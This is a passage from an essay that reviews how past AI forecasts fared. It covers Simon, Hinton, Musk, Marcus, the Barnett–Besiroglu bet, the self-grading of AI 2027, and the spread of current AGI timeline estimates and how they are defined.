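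He was also right to doubt the optimists' dates. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs. None of this had happened by 1967, and the chess prediction took forty years to come true. In 1965 Simon forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do, but in 1985 they were still very far from that.

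### Radiologists, drivers and programmers

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people "should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. He did not say that the job would disappear by 2021, although critics often remember it that way. Programs can now find some diseases on scans about as well as radiologists do. But reading scans is only part of the job, and ten years later hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones.

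Forecasts of driverless cars have been worse. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Tesla started a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car. Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries passengers without a driver in several American cities. But Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work until 2022, said in October 2025 that such cars were "nowhere near done", partly because remote staff still help them.

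The errors have been smaller in programming. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *2025 in ai predictions*, part of the blogger jessicata's yearly collection of dated forecasts, marks this as false. But Anthropic says that by May 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of the code merged at the company, so within Anthropic his prediction was early by months rather than decades.

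The same collection includes a forecast by the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser that models would work on their own for an eight-hour day by mid-2026. This came true in February if judged by METR's 50% time horizon, although that does not measure unattended work. Most of the forecasts about 2025 that jessicata scored were too optimistic. That may be partly because people who expect little from AI in the coming year have less reason to publish a forecast.

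### Marcus's dated predictions

In 2025 the sceptic Gary Marcus predicted that by the end of the year no single system would manage more than four of the tasks he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had chosen for a bet about 2027. jessicata scores this as correct, and thinks AI could perhaps do one of the tasks, a test of reading comprehension. A commenter argued that Claude Opus 4.5 could probably do another, writing more than 10,000 lines of code without a bug, but Marcus's prediction would still be correct with both tasks counted.

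One of Marcus's older predictions looks weaker. In May 2022 he offered Musk a $100,000 bet about five things AI would not be able to do in 2029. One was converting proofs from mathematical papers into a form a computer can check. Models now write long computer-checkable proofs themselves, three years before the deadline, although Marcus's wording covered any proof in the literature. Another was working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, which no robot has been shown to do.

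### A bet that the cautious side conceded

Matthew Barnett and Besiroglu were cautious about how soon AGI would arrive. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (April 2022), they listed seven achievements and bet money, at even odds, that no more than one would happen before 2026. They also offered a second bet, at three to one in their favour, that no more than one would happen before 2030. Barnett later explained what he had missed about each.

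| Achievement | Barnett's later comment |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Guessing already scores 25% |
| A training run using $10^{30}$ operations or $1 billion of hardware | The existing trend would soon reach it |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems | About 80% of the problems are routine |
| Over 80% on the hardest programming problems in APPS | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
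| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Possibly easier than it had sounded |
| A robot that unloads a dishwasher reliably at near human speed | He still thought they were right |
| Tesla's cars make under one major mistake in 100,000 miles | Most people drive further than that in a lifetime |

Barnett conceded in March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Tamay Besiroglu conceded that December. Models have since passed the mathematics and programming tests, but the conditions about the robot and Tesla's cars were still unmet in 2025.

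Losing the second bet does not mean that Barnett had been sure of winning it. He and Besiroglu stood to gain $1,500 or lose $500, so if $p$ is their chance of winning, their expected gain was

$$1500p - 500(1 - p)$$

dollars, which is positive whenever $p$ is above 25%. Barnett said at the time that he would probably lose, but that the odds made the bet worth taking.

By the end of 2022, Barnett had changed his mind about AI timelines as well as the bet. In *Updating my AI timelines*, Barnett (2022) wrote that ChatGPT had persuaded him that long chains of reasoning were a weaker barrier for language models than he had thought. He had also underestimated what scaling could achieve and how much companies might spend on it, and he now expected regulation to cause a delay of three to ten years instead of twenty. His median forecast became 2047 for transformative AI, meaning AI that makes the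 world economy grow by more than 30% a year or has an effect of similar importance.

Other cautious forecasters have made errors like those in the table. Participants in a tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of relevant publications. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found no overall bias across all the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well experts predict, asked its panel to predict the best score in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test. The median expert said 14%, and models have already reached 33%. In these examples, cautious forecasters underestimated progress on tests, and optimists made their worst errors about jobs and driving.

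### How the authors of AI 2027 graded it

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and quickly becomes far more capable than people. The authors later compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened and concluded that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They have since put the figure nearer 75%.

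If that pace stayed constant, an event that the scenario places two years after publication would take

$$\frac{24}{0.65} \approx 37 \text{ months} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{24}{0.75} = 32 \text{ months}$$

and would move from April 2027 to May 2028 or December 2027. That is a small error compared with Simon's. The title also overstates how early the authors expected AGI. When they published it, they gave roughly 2028 as their median for a system that could do any coding task better than a leading company's best engineer.

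However, 2025 was the easiest part of the scenario to predict, because it mostly continued existing trends. The later parts depend on AI speeding up AI research, and nobody can grade them yet. People who grade their own forecasts may also be lenient, although a grade of 65% is some evidence that these authors were not.

### Always twenty years away

A common joke is that AGI has been twenty years away for decades. *How We’re Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested this on 257 predictions that two researchers had gathered by searching the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint for a range and the median for a group of experts.

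Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 predictions as coming from experts, and 21 of those put AI 16 to 25 years away. So did 13 of the other 33 predictions. Fifteen older predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts predicted no differently from anyone else. They also checked whether forecasters tend to place AI at the end of their own lives, just in time to save them, and found that only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of that point.

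Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion about experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that their spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had instead used a column that recorded how each prediction was justified, so the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appeared as both expert and non-expert. They accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's occupation.

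| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The joke therefore fits people who work on AGI much better than it fits AI researchers in general. Optimists are probably more likely to choose that work. *AI Timelines*, by Grace's research group AI Impacts, suggests that this selection could make experts' forecasts decades too early, and that journals and newspapers are also more likely to publish predictions of an early arrival. AI Impacts also found that predictions in surveys are about a decade later than those people volunteer in public.

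AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports that all six public predictions from before 1980 in the database were more optimistic than the median. A larger survey from the 1970s was not, and most of the computer scientists who answered it thought that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. They were right, though they are less well known than optimists such as Herbert Simon.

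### Why current forecasts differ

Current forecasts of AGI range from 2028 to the next century. jessicata records the dates given by Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*. His dates come from a model with every parameter set to his median estimate.

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
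| Lifland, 2025 | AI that automates coding | May 2031 |
| Lifland, 2025 | Superintelligence | July 2034 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | Most of the expert panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | Most of the expert panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
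| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

Part of this range comes from differing definitions. Metaculus counts an AI as "weakly general" if it passes a few tests, including a form of the Turing test and an old video game. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Barnett's own forecasts vary widely with the definition. Between about 2021 and 2023, his median for AI that does very well on college exams moved from about 2030 to 2025, while his median for AI that radically transforms human life moved from about 2070 to 2047.

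But different definitions don't fully explain the gap. The harder Metaculus question also requires a robot to assemble a model car, which the institute's definition does not, and its date is still 18 years earlier than the experts'. The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. They give that an 80% chance, so they put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about $0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%$, and their median would be later without that assumption.

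The two dates from the AI Impacts survey contradict each other. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation, yet researchers expected machines to be able to do every occupation 69 years later than every task. Both questions asked what would be possible, not what employers would adopt. The most likely explanation is that people answer differently when they picture a surgeon or a teacher than when they picture a list of tasks. The median date for every task also changed quickly, as it had been 2060 a year earlier.

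None of these groups has a record of predicting AGI correctly, because it has not happened. Superforecasters are people who have forecast unusually well, mostly on political and economic questions over a few months or years. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* notes that there is limited evidence that their skill carries over to technical fields or distant dates. Metaculus forecasts come from whoever chooses to take part. Overall, AI Impacts judges that predictions about AI are less reliable than many other kinds but may still be fairly informative.

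### From past mistakes to AGI

Sceptics have sometimes been right, as Dreyfus was about Simon's dates and Marcus was about 2025. They can seem to have always been wrong partly because many of them predict that a machine will never do something. Such a prediction is settled only if a machine does the thing, which proves the prediction wrong.

People also remember mistakes better than successes. Suppose, for illustration, that sceptics make 100 predictions with deadlines and get 30 wrong. If people remember half of the wrong ones but only one in twenty of the right ones, they will remember 15 failures and three or four successes. The sceptics will seem to have been wrong about 80% of the time, when they were wrong only 30% of the time. The same effect also makes optimists look worse, since Hinton's remark about radiologists is more famous than any forecast that came true.

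Dreyfus thought that computers would play chess badly because they lacked the human kind of judgement that good chess required. Deep Blue showed that good chess did not require it. According to *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, IBM's own staff said that Kasparov played with insight and imagination, while their machine just worked through billions of possibilities. Anyone who now argues that machines cannot do a task because it needs real understanding is relying on a kind of reasoning that has often been wrong.

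Optimists have also read too much into tests by treating a pass as a step towards AGI. The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* reports that some scientists hailed Deep Blue's victory as a landmark on the way to human-level intelligence. But the machine could only play chess. Barnett chose MATH for his bet because its creators called it difficult, and when he finally read the problems he found that many were simple calculations. The best score when he made the bet was only 6.9%, but it came from a version of GPT-2 with further training, and the researchers had not given any larger model the same training. The later scores showed that he had misjudged the test, not that AGI was near.

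The argument from past mistakes can be used just as easily against optimists, since every predicted date for AGI that has already passed was wrong. Those failures don't show that AGI will never arrive, because we would expect to see them whether it is coming late or not at all.
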